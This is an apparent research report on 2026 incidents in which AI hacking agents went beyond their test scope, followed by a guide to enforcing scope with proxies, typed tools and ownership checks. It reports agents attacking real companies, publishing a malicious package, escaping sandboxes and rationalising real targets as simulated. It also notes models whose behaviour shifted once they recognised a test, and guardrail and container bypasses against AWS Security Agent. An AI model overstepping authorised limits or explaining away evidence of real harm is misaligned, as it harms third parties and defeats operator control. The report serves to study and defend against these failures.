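Resampling from an edited transcript is better at showing what an agent responds to than at estimating how often a fresh run would go wrong. The transcript still contains everything the agent did earlier, including any harmful actions, and models tend to keep behaving as they have so far.

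### No stated scope

Opus 4.7 is the clearest test of whether a missing scope mattered, because it usually identified the company it was attacking as real. When researchers interrupted the attack at various points to question it, it answered that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorisation 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it answered every time that the authorisation did not cover one. Without such prompting, its reasoning questioned ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of re-runs.

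The researchers then edited the transcript at the point where the agent had found the company.

| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, tried to bypass a login, or scanned | Left the company alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 31% |
| Domain record showing a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 33% |
| Banner on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 77% |
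| Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The domain record made little difference, which is unsurprising because the agent already believed the company was real. The banner cut the more aggressive actions by nine-tenths, and the operator's note stopped all contact. The percentages are consistent with 48 re-runs per row. If so, an observed rate of zero is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 6%.

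The timing of an instruction also affected whether the agent stopped. The researchers inserted a reminder to Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The agent stopped in 90% of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing in its context, 55% after it had taken one more turn, 45% after two and 40% after three. It never stopped without a reminder. The rates are all multiples of 5%, so the samples were probably small and the decline from 55% to 40% could be chance. The fall from 90% to 40% is less likely to be, and Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. It calls this a momentum effect, in which a few turns of the agent's own activity can outweigh an instruction.

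### A task with no way to finish

The internal research model searched for other machines after its environment shut down the target. In one experiment, the researchers added an instruction allowing it to end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. The model then stopped in every re-run within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. When the re-runs started from a later point, where the model was already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten turns only 40% of the time. Permission to quit is apparently much more effective before the agent has started on an alternative. The early Opus 4.6, which repeatedly tried to quit, might well have done no harm if the quit command had worked.

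With no way to end the task, the internal model kept looking for targets even when it correctly believed that the internet was real. When researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence of this, it attacked none of the real targets, but it always began looking for simulated ones. An agent that keeps searching like this has many chances to mistake someone's real server for part of the exercise.

Impossible tasks don't explain every case, since some of AISI's agents overstepped on a challenge they could have solved as intended. Mythos 5's exercise at Anthropic may also have been solvable. Anthropic considers it plausible, though not certain, that the exercise's designers intended the agent to upload a malicious package. If so, the agent found the intended solution but carried it out on the real PyPI.

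### The false statement about internet access

An agent that believes it has no internet access has good reason to think a working website is fake. In August, Anthropic suggested that the statement that the models had no internet access may have led them to question whether the systems they saw were real. None of the resampling results isolates the effect of that statement, so this explanation is plausible but has not been measured.

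This kind of behaviour can occur without the statement, though. Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in AISI's test, where internet access was intended. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model treated two unconnected software developers as legitimate targets because keywords and network names happened to match.

Anthropic now asks evaluators to tell an agent that it should not access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. If somebody misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, whereas a statement that the agent has no access becomes false and leaves the agent to guess what else in the prompt is wrong.

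### Biased reasoning

Anthropic diagnosed two problems with the models themselves. The first is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. To measure it, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the agent clearly treated the evidence as real in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions, described it as part of a simulation for 72%, and ignored the question for 27%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the copies had to answer the question and the agent didn't, but that can't explain why the agent so rarely concluded that the system was real when it did take a view.

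Mythos 5 noticed that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups suggested that the internet was real. In its next step, it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be an actual attack and unacceptable, but then concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated.

The agent also became less likely to say that its actions might affect real systems, even as the evidence that the internet was real grew. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the agent about this possibility. The share of answers acknowledging it peaked at about 88% shortly after the agent had settled on the package plan, fell to about 15% by action 250, and was close to zero when the agent published the package around action 1,400. The software around the model may have caused part of the change, because the share jumped back to about 40% after the orchestrator replaced older context with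 a summary for the second time.

The internal research model considered more carefully whether the system was real, using roughly 50,000 tokens, but still reached the wrong conclusion. It treated 31% of the evidence from that period as signs of a real system, compared with 66% for a separate copy that saw each item alone. Some of the evidence was mixed. For example, some replies came back too fast for a connection to a distant server. When the researchers re-ran the deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

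It is less clear whether Mythos 5 believed its own account. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic also used a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. The agent called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the tool picked up an internal signal that the surroundings were real. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

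### Recklessness

The second explanation is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when doing so could cause harm. The best evidence is an experiment in which a change in Mythos 5's stated beliefs did not change its actions.

The researchers restarted the transcript just before the agent committed to uploading the package, and added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details. This evidence raised the share of re-runs in which the agent said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the agent went ahead in about 45% of re-runs either way. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told explicitly that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of re-runs.

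Biased reasoning alone doesn't explain this well. If a mistaken belief had been driving the attack, weakening the belief should have made the attack less likely. But Mythos 5 seems to have continued as long as there was some chance that the target was fake. In one exchange, it put the probability of a real target at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding anyway, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. When researchers challenged it in this way after it had admitted some risk of real harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time. An agent like this that had strayed from the shop's staging site to the payment provider would not stop just because the certificate looked genuine.

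The internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company, but this may have been luck. When restarted from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs. If it had the same independent chance of backing off in every further ten actions, it would still be attacking after 100 more actions 57% of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Evidence that the company was real still had some influence, since the model never backed off in re-runs where the company's name was replaced with a fictional one. When researchers began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it backed off every time.

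### Possible causes in training

Anthropic did not find a single root cause in training. One suspected cause is that models learn to expect simulations because so many of their training environments are simulated. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that the website or application was fake. It was right in training, but the habit is dangerous in a model that cannot reliably tell real systems from simulated ones.

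There is better evidence about the effect of a few training environments that Anthropic left out of the released Mythos 5. Their tasks were impossible, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and another without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. A later comparison started from a partly trained model that averaged about 5.2 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Training it with a wider set of such environments reduced the score to 2.8, while the released Mythos 5, which started from the same model, scored 4.1.

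Flawed training tasks may be another cause, because a model can earn rewards on them by cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The same model did not behave as badly before this training.

### Replications in a simulated internet

Anthropic also built new exercises to test whole runs, in which a model acting as an automated auditor plays the websites and people that an agent meets. In the capture-the-flag version, the only solution lies outside the stated scope. Anthropic reports 150 runs of this exercise. A severely harmful action is one that involves faking an identity, planting something malicious, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. A second set of exercises tests whether agents try to leave their isolated environment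 during ordinary technical work.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag exercise | Attempted escape during technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 improve greatly on Mythos 5, but in the first exercise they did no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. Both of those older models had attacked real outsiders, one of them in an early version. A rate of around 20% in this exercise is therefore not evidence that a model is safe.

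The table also suggests that biased reasoning does not fully explain Mythos 5's actions. On Anthropic's separate test for biased reasoning, Mythos 5 averaged about 4 out of 10, slightly better than Opus 4.7, yet it took severely harmful actions almost four times as often as Opus 4.7 did. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2 on the same test.

None of the eight models attacked a simulated Hugging Face in a simplified version of the OpenAI incident. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs.

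All these figures come from replications, which are themselves simulations. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly described something about the situation as fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24% it treated the infrastructure as real but the people or companies as bots or actors. The auditor also actively tries to provoke bad behaviour. Both facts suggest that the rates are higher than in real tests.

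Tests may also understate harmful behaviour, if models behave better when they recognise a test. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the system card for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, a low rate of harmful actions in a newer model could reflect better judgement or better recognition of tests.

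In AISI's replications, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the model often decided that the people it was targeting were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people, so a sincere belief that everything is fake cannot explain those attacks. Models from other developers gave similar results, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said it is in a simulation. The real incidents support this recommendation, because Mythos 5 wrongly said it was in a simulation during them too.

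### Operational failure or misaligned model

In July, Anthropic described what happened as an operational failure. At the end of August it described a failure of operational security together with two alignment issues, and in September it described the behaviour as misaligned. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims in July about what the models believed.

From the start, AISI blamed both the agent's persistence and the design of AISI's own test. In October it examined the model's role more closely, and Anthropic published a separate assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training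 or because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

The set-up does not fully explain the agents' behaviour, because different models acted differently in the same position. When researchers gave several models the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 chose the package plan, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 held back every time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time and Mythos 5 only about 23%. Which models held back most also depended on the situation. At the point where the internal research model turned to its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back, while Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time.

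The model alone doesn't explain the incidents either, because small changes to the set-up had very large effects. A note from the operator ended Opus 4.7's attacks, and permission to quit kept the internal model from starting one. How much the model and the set-up each contributed differs between incidents. Opus 4.7's incident looks closest to an operational failure, since the agent responded to clear signs that it lacked permission. Mythos 5's is much harder to blame on the set-up, because the agent continued despite strong evidence that the internet was real.

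The harm would not have reached outsiders if the network had been closed or the model had not misused it, so dividing the blame into percentages makes no sense. A firm that buys a testing agent can do little about the model's training, but it controls the prompt, the targets and the network.

### What written scope can and cannot do

The easiest of these controls to add is a written scope. Anthropic now asks evaluators to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to confirm beforehand that the task is solvable. AISI had previously been unsure whether models with alignment training needed explicit prohibitions. The results for Opus 4.7 suggest that such a statement can be enough to prevent an attack.

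But in the replications, even the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about a third of capture-the-flag runs, although the exercise had a stated scope. A scope at the top of the prompt may also be more than a thousand actions back by the time the agent faces a dangerous decision. The orchestrator could repeat the scope on every turn, which should reduce the momentum effect, but Mythos 5 failed to stop immediately in 10% of re-runs even when the reminder came last. If an agent had an independent 10% chance of failing at each of ten dangerous decisions, it would fail at least once 65% of the time.

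The wording of an agent's instructions also affects whether it stays within its task. An instruction to attack only the shop's machines doesn't protect the payment provider if a false settings page has convinced the agent that the provider's server belongs to the shop. A list of exact addresses is better because the agent can check a proposed target against it, but the agent still has to make the check and accept the result. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) therefore states that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. For the shop's test, that means a program outside the model has to block requests to any address that isn't on the list.

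## Checking and enforcing which systems the agent may reach

An operator can apply a scope rule in the prompt, in a check on each call the model proposes, inside the tool that carries out the call, or on the network. A rule in the prompt works only if the model follows it. Enforcing the rule on the network avoids this problem, but network traffic contains much less information about the purpose of the agent's actions.

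### Four places for a scope rule

Only a rule in the prompt can draw on the model's understanding. An agent told to leave the payment provider alone may recognise the provider's name on a server that nobody listed. But nothing forces the model to act on what it recognises, and Anthropic's re-runs showed that an instruction can lose much of its effect within a few turns. The model also learns of some events too late to prevent them. For example, a page-fetching tool that follows redirects automatically has already contacted the other machine by the time the model sees the page.

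The orchestrator can check a proposed call before the worker runs it. The check can compare the call's target with a list, consider the agent's recent actions, and refuse the call. This suits a page-fetching tool, whose target is a separate argument, much better than a shell, where the text of a command doesn't always show which machines it will contact.

The check also misses any call that doesn't pass through it. AWS (2026) fixed a flaw in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents, that let a logged-in user run an agent's tools while bypassing the model and the associated security controls. The user could still run only the tools configured for that agent.

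Code inside the tool has access to more exact information. It can look up the IP address it is about to contact, and it can stop at every redirect. But each check covers only one tool. If the page-fetching tool refuses to contact the payment provider but the agent also has a shell with open network access, the agent can still reach the provider through the shell.

Egress control is a network rule about which outside addresses a machine may contact. It covers all traffic leaving the worker, whichever program sent it. A simple firewall filters this traffic by numerical address and port (a number that identifies a service on a machine). Because most web traffic is encrypted, the firewall can't distinguish a request that reads a page from one that deletes a customer's record. A proxy, which receives the worker's requests and passes them on, can distinguish them if it decrypts the traffic. Neither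 can control what happens beyond the target, such as a card payment that the staging server triggers.

A network rule can also be less complete than described. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) describes an environment that AWS had advertised as completely isolated but that still allowed DNS lookups. AWS later closed this gap.

### What the June audit found about guardrails

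Seven of the 12 open-source testing agents in the June 2026 audit had guardrails meant to limit what the agent could do. Pasquini and colleagues found that none of these guardrails restrained a worker once an attacker was running code on it, because all seven checked only the actions the model proposed.

RedAmon, for example, has a list of about 150 sensitive domains, including government sites and financial institutions. It checks targets against the list when the operator sets up a test, and a language model judges each tool call during the run. Neither measure covers the traffic that leaves the worker. An attacker's code makes no tool calls, so the model could not block it, however accurate its judgments. The operator would see nothing unusual on screen and could reliably notice the attack only by reading the worker's raw logs.

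Pasquini and colleagues conclude that none of the guardrails is effective. That is right when an attacker controls the worker, but too strong in general. In most of the 2026 incidents, nobody had taken over the worker, and the agent proposed the harmful actions itself. A check with a correct list could have refused Claude Opus 4.7's requests to the real company whose name resembled its target's. But the audit also found that most of the lists were easy to bypass, so a persistent agent might bypass them without an attacker's help.

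The rule should be enforced where traffic leaves the worker, because a proxy that the agent can switch off provides little control. Pasquini and colleagues propose a proxy outside the worker that carries all of its traffic. The orchestrator holds the list of permitted destinations, and only the user can change the list or approve a change that the model suggests. This design rules out tools that let the agent edit its own scope, such as the one in PortSwigger's agent, unless a person approves each edit. In a bulletin about a flaw in a tool that sends web requests, AWS (2026) similarly advised users who could not yet upgrade to set any proxy outside the tool, not through it.

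The proposed design treats the worker as disposable: it holds no secrets, and any tool that needs a key has to work through the orchestrator. Pasquini and colleagues therefore see little benefit in policing individual commands on the worker, as long as the network rule contains their effects. They attacked existing systems, so they support the new design more with argument than with test results.

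Parts of it already exist in general-purpose software. *Sandboxing AI Agents, Trivy Compromised, Pentesting AWS' AI Pentester*, an issue of the security newsletter tl;dr sec, describes OpenShell, an NVIDIA system that can restrict outgoing web requests by method and path. It also describes IronCurtain, a personal assistant that can run an agent in a container with no network connection of its own. The agent has only fake keys, which a proxy replaces with real ones.

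### Checking a request step by step

Suppose the security firm puts a proxy of this kind between its worker and the internet. The approved list has two entries, one for the staging server and one for the payment provider's server. Each entry gives the host name, such as staging.shop.example, and the numerical address that the host's owner has confirmed. Both allow access only during the agreed week and on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. The staging entry allows any method, but the payment entry allows only GET requests.

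For every request, the proxy follows these steps:

1. It puts the web address in a standard form. Programs can write the same address in several ways, for instance with capital letters or without the port number. If the proxy can't interpret an address with certainty, it refuses the request.
2. It looks up the host name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns the numerical address of a machine. Some names have several addresses, and the proxy has to check any that it might use.
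3. It compares the host, address, port, method and current time with the approved list.
4. It connects only to the numerical address it has just checked. A second lookup could return a different one.
5. If the reply is a redirect, it starts again from the first step with the new web address.
6. It refuses anything that doesn't match. It also refuses when the lookup fails or the list is unavailable.
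7. It logs the request, the numerical address, the verdict and the version of the list it used, but leaves out passwords and session tokens.

The comparison in the third step has to match a single entry in full. Let *h* be the host in a request, *a* the numerical address, *p* the port, *m* the method and *t* the time. The proxy allows the request only if the list contains an entry *e* such that

*h* = *h*ₑ, *a* ∈ *A*ₑ, *p* ∈ *P*ₑ, *m* ∈ *M*ₑ and *t* ∈ *T*ₑ,

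where the capital letters stand for the sets of values that the entry permits. A simpler program might keep one list of approved hosts and another of approved methods. It would then let the agent send a POST request to the payment provider, because the provider is on the list of hosts and POST is on the list of methods.

| Request from the worker | What the proxy finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| POST an order with an altered price to the staging site | Everything matches the staging entry | Allow |
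| GET the provider's payment page during checkout | Everything matches the payment entry | Allow |
| POST test input to the provider's server, which a false settings page lists as a test machine | The payment entry allows only GET | Refuse |
| GET a staging page that redirects to the live shop | The staging page matches; the live shop has no entry | Allow the first request, refuse the redirect |
| GET a staging page after the site's name has begun to point to another machine | The host matches, but the numerical address does not | Refuse |
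| GET a staging page an hour after the agreed week has ended | Everything matches except the time | Refuse |

The false settings page doesn't affect the proxy's decision because the proxy never reads it. The new address for the staging site could be an attack, or the shop may have moved the site. The proxy can't distinguish these cases, so someone at the security firm has to ask the shop. Cloud providers change addresses fairly often, so a strict list will sometimes interrupt a legitimate test.

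The payment entry can still let test input reach the provider, because a GET request can carry it in the URL. The firm could narrow the entry to the exact path of the payment page, but that page probably needs variable details such as an order number. Traffic that isn't a web request, such as a port scan, has no HTTP method to compare, so the rule has to rely on the address, port and time.

### Proving who owns the target

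Checks that use the same list of allowed addresses will share its errors. Suppose the model, following its prompt, would alone let through 10% of out-of-scope requests, and the proxy alone 1%. If they fail independently, one such request in 1,000 gets past both. But if the list includes a stranger's address by mistake, the model and the proxy will both approve requests to it.

Some commercial services therefore require proof of ownership before a test. AWS offers two methods for a public website. The customer can publish a string of text in a DNS TXT record, which holds free text and which only someone who controls the domain's records can add. The customer can instead set up a page on the web server that returns the string. AWS allows the test only after finding the string.

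Both methods show that somebody controls the domain's records or the web server at that moment, but not that this person has the authority to approve a test. An outside web designer or an intruder may be able to edit the shop's records. AWS leaves authorisation to the customer, who must have it for every system the test may affect.

A TXT record also doesn't show who runs the machine that a name points to. For both public methods, AWS treats proof for a domain as proof for its subdomains. If the shop verifies shop.example, the proof covers the live shop at www.shop.example as well as the staging site. It also covers help.shop.example, even if an outside help-desk company runs that site on its own servers. For tests inside a private network, the target's name must match the full verified name. The shop can similarly narrow its public test by verifying only staging.shop.example.

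According to AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing*, customers have to verify only the domain that they will actively test, not the outside services that the application depends on. This is sensible, since the shop can't add a record to the payment provider's domain. AWS's network blocks requests to anything outside the targets and the listed accessible services, but the payment provider is one of those services, so the block doesn't protect it.

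### Richard Fan's tests of AWS Security Agent

In March 2026 the researcher Richard Fan showed that the ownership check in AWS's agent, then called AWS Security Agent, could fail. According to tl;dr sec, Fan found five vulnerabilities in the agent. His post, *Pentesting a pentest agent*, discussed four and left out the fifth because AWS had not yet fixed it.

One of the flaws let Fan direct the agent at public websites he did not own, because the ownership check and the later test could apply to different targets. A customer could pass the check and still have the agent attack a third party.

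IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026), an article from a security advisory firm, recommends reconfirming ownership before every target and action, and stopping the agent if a DNS change, a redirect or untrusted content pushes it out of scope. More frequent checks shorten the time in which the address the agent connects to can come to differ from the one that was checked. The system can only rule out a mismatch by checking the exact address it then connects to.

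Fan also got the agent to attack its own environment. He gained full administrator access, escaped from the container, and reached the host machine and its cloud credentials. An attacker with that access might be able to change a network rule enforced on the same host, which is a good reason to run the proxy on a separate machine.

The other two findings concern harm to the customer. The agent sometimes chose more aggressive techniques than it needed. One of its probes for database injection used a command that deletes a table, which AWS gives as an example of what to avoid. The agent also copied users' passwords into its report without redacting them.

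Neither IANS nor tl;dr sec includes a statement from AWS about the findings. The newsletter's remark about the fifth flaw suggests that AWS had fixed the other four by then. According to AWS's security guidance for the product, which doesn't mention Fan, AWS monitors attempts to reach addresses outside the target and, if it detects abuse, ends every test running in the customer's account.

Fan's results show that a vendor can require proof of ownership and still attack somebody else's website. They don't show how often an ordinary customer's test hits the wrong site, because he tested only one product and was trying to make it fail. Fan concluded that website owners can do little to protect themselves from such tests and depend heavily on the vendor's safeguards. Customers have reason to worry too, because IANS warns that the traffic may appear to come from their own cloud accounts.

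### Shared services

An approved list works best when each name and address belongs to one organisation, but one host on a shared service may serve thousands of customers. If the shop keeps its product photographs with a cloud storage company, listing that company's host may also let the agent reach other customers' files. To prevent this, the list would have to name the shop's own storage area, and the proxy would have to read the full web address to enforce it.

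Checking that a destination has the expected name may not be enough, because an outsider may control it. AWS's *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913* (2026) reports that a plugin for AWS Security Agent uploaded customers' source code to a storage area without checking who owned it. An outsider who controlled the storage area could have received the code and any credentials in it. A rule that approved the whole storage service would have allowed the upload.

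Numerical addresses have the same weakness. Many websites use delivery networks, which keep copies of pages close to visitors and serve many companies from the same addresses. A firewall that allows the staging site's address may also allow hundreds of unrelated sites. The proxy in the example avoids this by requiring both the host and the address to match.

### Downloads and realistic tests

The simplest network rule allows only the target, but a testing agent often needs to reach other systems. It may have to download a tool for an unusual type of server, or read the results of payloads that make the target contact an outside server. For the shop's test, the security firm can add its own results server to the list of allowed systems and install the most common tools beforehand.

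In AISI's July test, agents had open internet access so that they could download tools. One agent used GitHub and an online file-transfer service to reach real people, and some of what it sent was harmful. An agent can reach outsiders through any permitted site that accepts uploads or messages, and many sites that programmers download from accept both.

An operator can close much of this gap by allowing the agent to download from such a site but not to upload or log in. It can also keep a local copy of a package repository, so the agent can get tools without access to the real one. Either measure would have made it much harder for Claude Mythos 5 to publish a malicious package on PyPI. However, the agent will sometimes need a tool the copy lacks. The shop would probably face only a short delay while somebody adds it. An evaluator trying to measure the most a model can do may underestimate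 the model, because a real attacker could have downloaded the tool.

AISI is adding fine-grained network controls to its cyber ranges, where agents practise attacking networks. It already used such controls in all its other evaluations. Staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, and AISI aims to keep the tests as realistic as they need to be.

### Anthropic's new network rules

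Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside organisations to run hacking evaluations without internet access by default. The environment may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service are kept outside the environment. Evaluators must verify the configuration before every evaluation.

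Before using a test environment, evaluators should also have the model look for weaknesses in the configuration and then try to escape. They should instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds. The attempt should run under close human supervision, without an internet connection and ideally inside a second isolated environment. This tests whether the barrier works as intended, which reading the settings cannot show.

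If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. Anthropic has also set its own computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

Its review of recent internal evaluations suggests that verification is worth the effort. In evaluations run inside Anthropic's own isolation software, the review found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find several configuration errors that models had used, although none led to harm outside the test environment. Configuration errors may therefore be a more common problem than skilled escapes, at least at Anthropic.

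A working network block would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, because the agents got online only through a configuration error. It would have given less protection in OpenAI's case, where the agents used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed environment. Software that enforces a network rule can also have flaws, and an agent that is good at finding flaws may discover one. Anthropic has moved its riskiest internal hacking evaluations to stronger isolation and is having unreleased models try to break out of the underlying software. Neither Anthropic nor AISI has yet reported how much the new network rules reduce the rate of out-of-scope actions.

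### Harm to permitted systems

A list of approved destinations doesn't protect the systems on it. The agent could delete every order on the staging site, and each request would be allowed because the site is on the list.

The firm could tighten the entry by removing some methods, but this soon interferes with the test. Without DELETE, for example, the agent could not check whether a DELETE request lets one customer delete another's order. Without POST, it could not log in to many sites. The proxy also can't distinguish a test account's order from that of a real customer whose data the shop copied into staging, unless somebody supplies that information.

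## Restricting what each tool can do

To protect the systems on the approved list, the operator also has to restrict the agent's tools. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the authority and resources its current task needs. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) adds that these limits should hold even when the agent receives unexpected input or only partly understands what the user wants.

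*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle at five levels: which tools are visible to the agent, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which arguments the agent may pass, how much output goes back to the model, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. Hiding a tool from a testing agent often achieves little, because the agent can write its own replacement. According to *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated penetration testing with language models, most research systems give the agent a Python interpreter, and many also provide a shell.

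### A separate tool for each kind of action

The most useful split is to have separate tools for reading pages, replaying recorded requests and delivering payloads. The security firm can then enable only the page-reading tool while the agent surveys the staging site. If the agent misunderstands something at that stage, it can only request more pages, which is mostly harmless, although a badly built site may change data when the agent fetches a page.

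Each tool should take typed arguments, which accept only values of a declared kind. For example, the replay tool could take the number of a recorded request, the field to alter, the new value and a repeat count between one and five. It would have no argument for the server name, because the orchestrator would copy that from the recording. A program can check such a call just by comparing values, but to check a shell command it would have to determine what the command will do.

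The new value still has to be free text, because test input can take any form. The mediator that Noumi and colleagues describe cleans the arguments of each call and rejects any that contain a second target. This helps only if the mediator detects the second target, so the tool should also send the text only as data and never pass it to a shell.

Tools need time limits as well. Noumi and colleagues describe a scan that normally took under an hour but once ran for six, because nothing told one of its tools when to stop. They model the running time *X* of such a tool with a Pareto distribution, in which a few runs last extremely long:

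*P*(*X* > *x*) = (*x*ₘ / *x*)^α for *x* ≥ *x*ₘ.

Here *x*ₘ is the shortest possible run, and a smaller α means that very long runs are more common. When α is 1 or less, the average running time is infinite. If a completed run is worth *v* and each minute of running costs *c*, the best time limit is

β* = α*v* / *c*.

A run still going after β minutes has about an α/β chance of finishing in the next minute, so waiting is worthwhile as long as that chance multiplied by *v* exceeds *c*. If a completed run is worth 60 minutes of running costs and α is 0.5, the limit is 30 minutes. Noumi and colleagues use that limit for the database-injection tool on their platform, along with a 60-minute ceiling per session.

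They also find that setting the limit too high costs less than setting it too low. That holds for the operator's computing bill, but a tool that attacks somebody's server may do damage every extra minute. The cost *c* should include that risk, and doubling *c* halves the limit. A time limit doesn't cap the number of requests, since a fast tool can send thousands in half an hour, so the replay tool also needs limits on requests per second and per test.

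### Test accounts and payloads that only detect

The permissions on an agent's login largely determine which records the agent can damage. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a test on a university network in which the agent had a dedicated login. Its prompt included an instruction to use the login only on addresses in scope. Even if the agent had ignored that instruction, the login's permissions would have limited the damage.

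The shop should create two test accounts, each with a few orders. The agent can then check, without touching real customers' data, whether one customer can delete another's order. The firm knows the test orders' numbers, so it can program the replay tool to refuse requests to delete any other order. The network proxy could not do this.

In their experiments on false evidence, Chen and colleagues told their agents not to take destructive actions and to support each finding with a concrete request and response. These were only instructions, but tools can enforce part of them. One payload tool can offer only tests meant to leave data unchanged. Payloads that alter data can go in a second tool, which stays off until the agent has a finding that it cannot prove without altering data.

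The table shows how the firm might set permissions for the shop's test. The numbers are illustrative.

| Tool | On the staging site | On the payment provider | Limit enforced outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a page | Any page | The checkout page only | 2 requests per second |
| Replay a request | Logged in as either test account; changes to test orders only | Not allowed | 5 repeats per call, 200 requests per test |
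| Send a payload that detects a flaw | Any page or form | Not allowed | 1,000 requests per test |
| Send a payload that changes data | Test orders only; off by default | Not allowed | 10 requests per test |
| Run a shell command | No access; works on saved files only | Not allowed | 30 minutes per command, no network connection |

The shell is still useful for searching saved pages or decoding a file. The main drawback of this set-up is that the agent may miss flaws that its tools cannot test for. A firm that suspects such a flaw could give the shell access to the staging site for part of the test, but the limits on individual orders would then not apply. There is no agreed way to judge this trade-off. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends counting wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

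### Keeping keys and privileges out of the worker

Typed tools restrict what the model can request, but not what an attacker can do with code already running on the worker. In their June 2026 audit, Pasquini and colleagues found that such an attacker could reach secrets in 11 of the 12 systems and compromise the operator's machine in some way in 10. They report that the attacker could run any code on that machine in eight systems according to the text, but nine according to the summary table.

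The secrets included keys to paid model accounts and, in some systems, records of earlier tests. Those records can contain other clients' passwords and descriptions of their unfixed flaws. One hostile target could therefore expose companies the security firm tested months before.

The worker needs hardly any of this access. Besides the network proxy, the architecture that Pasquini and colleagues propose includes these limits on the worker:

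- **Keys.** The orchestrator holds them all, and the operator should treat anything stored on the worker as public.
- **Files.** The worker cannot write to the orchestrator's files. If it could change a file that the orchestrator later loads as code or settings, an attacker who controlled one would soon control both. Results instead pass through a single narrow channel into an isolated folder, where a program or a person can inspect them.
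- **Lifetime.** Each test starts with a fresh worker, so that nothing left by one target is present during the next client's test.
- **Network privileges.** Some tools, such as port scanners, need low-level network access that containers don't normally have. Granting it to the whole worker weakens the barrier around it. The proposed design puts each such tool in its own worker, which accepts only the tool's ordinary options and doesn't let the model run other code.

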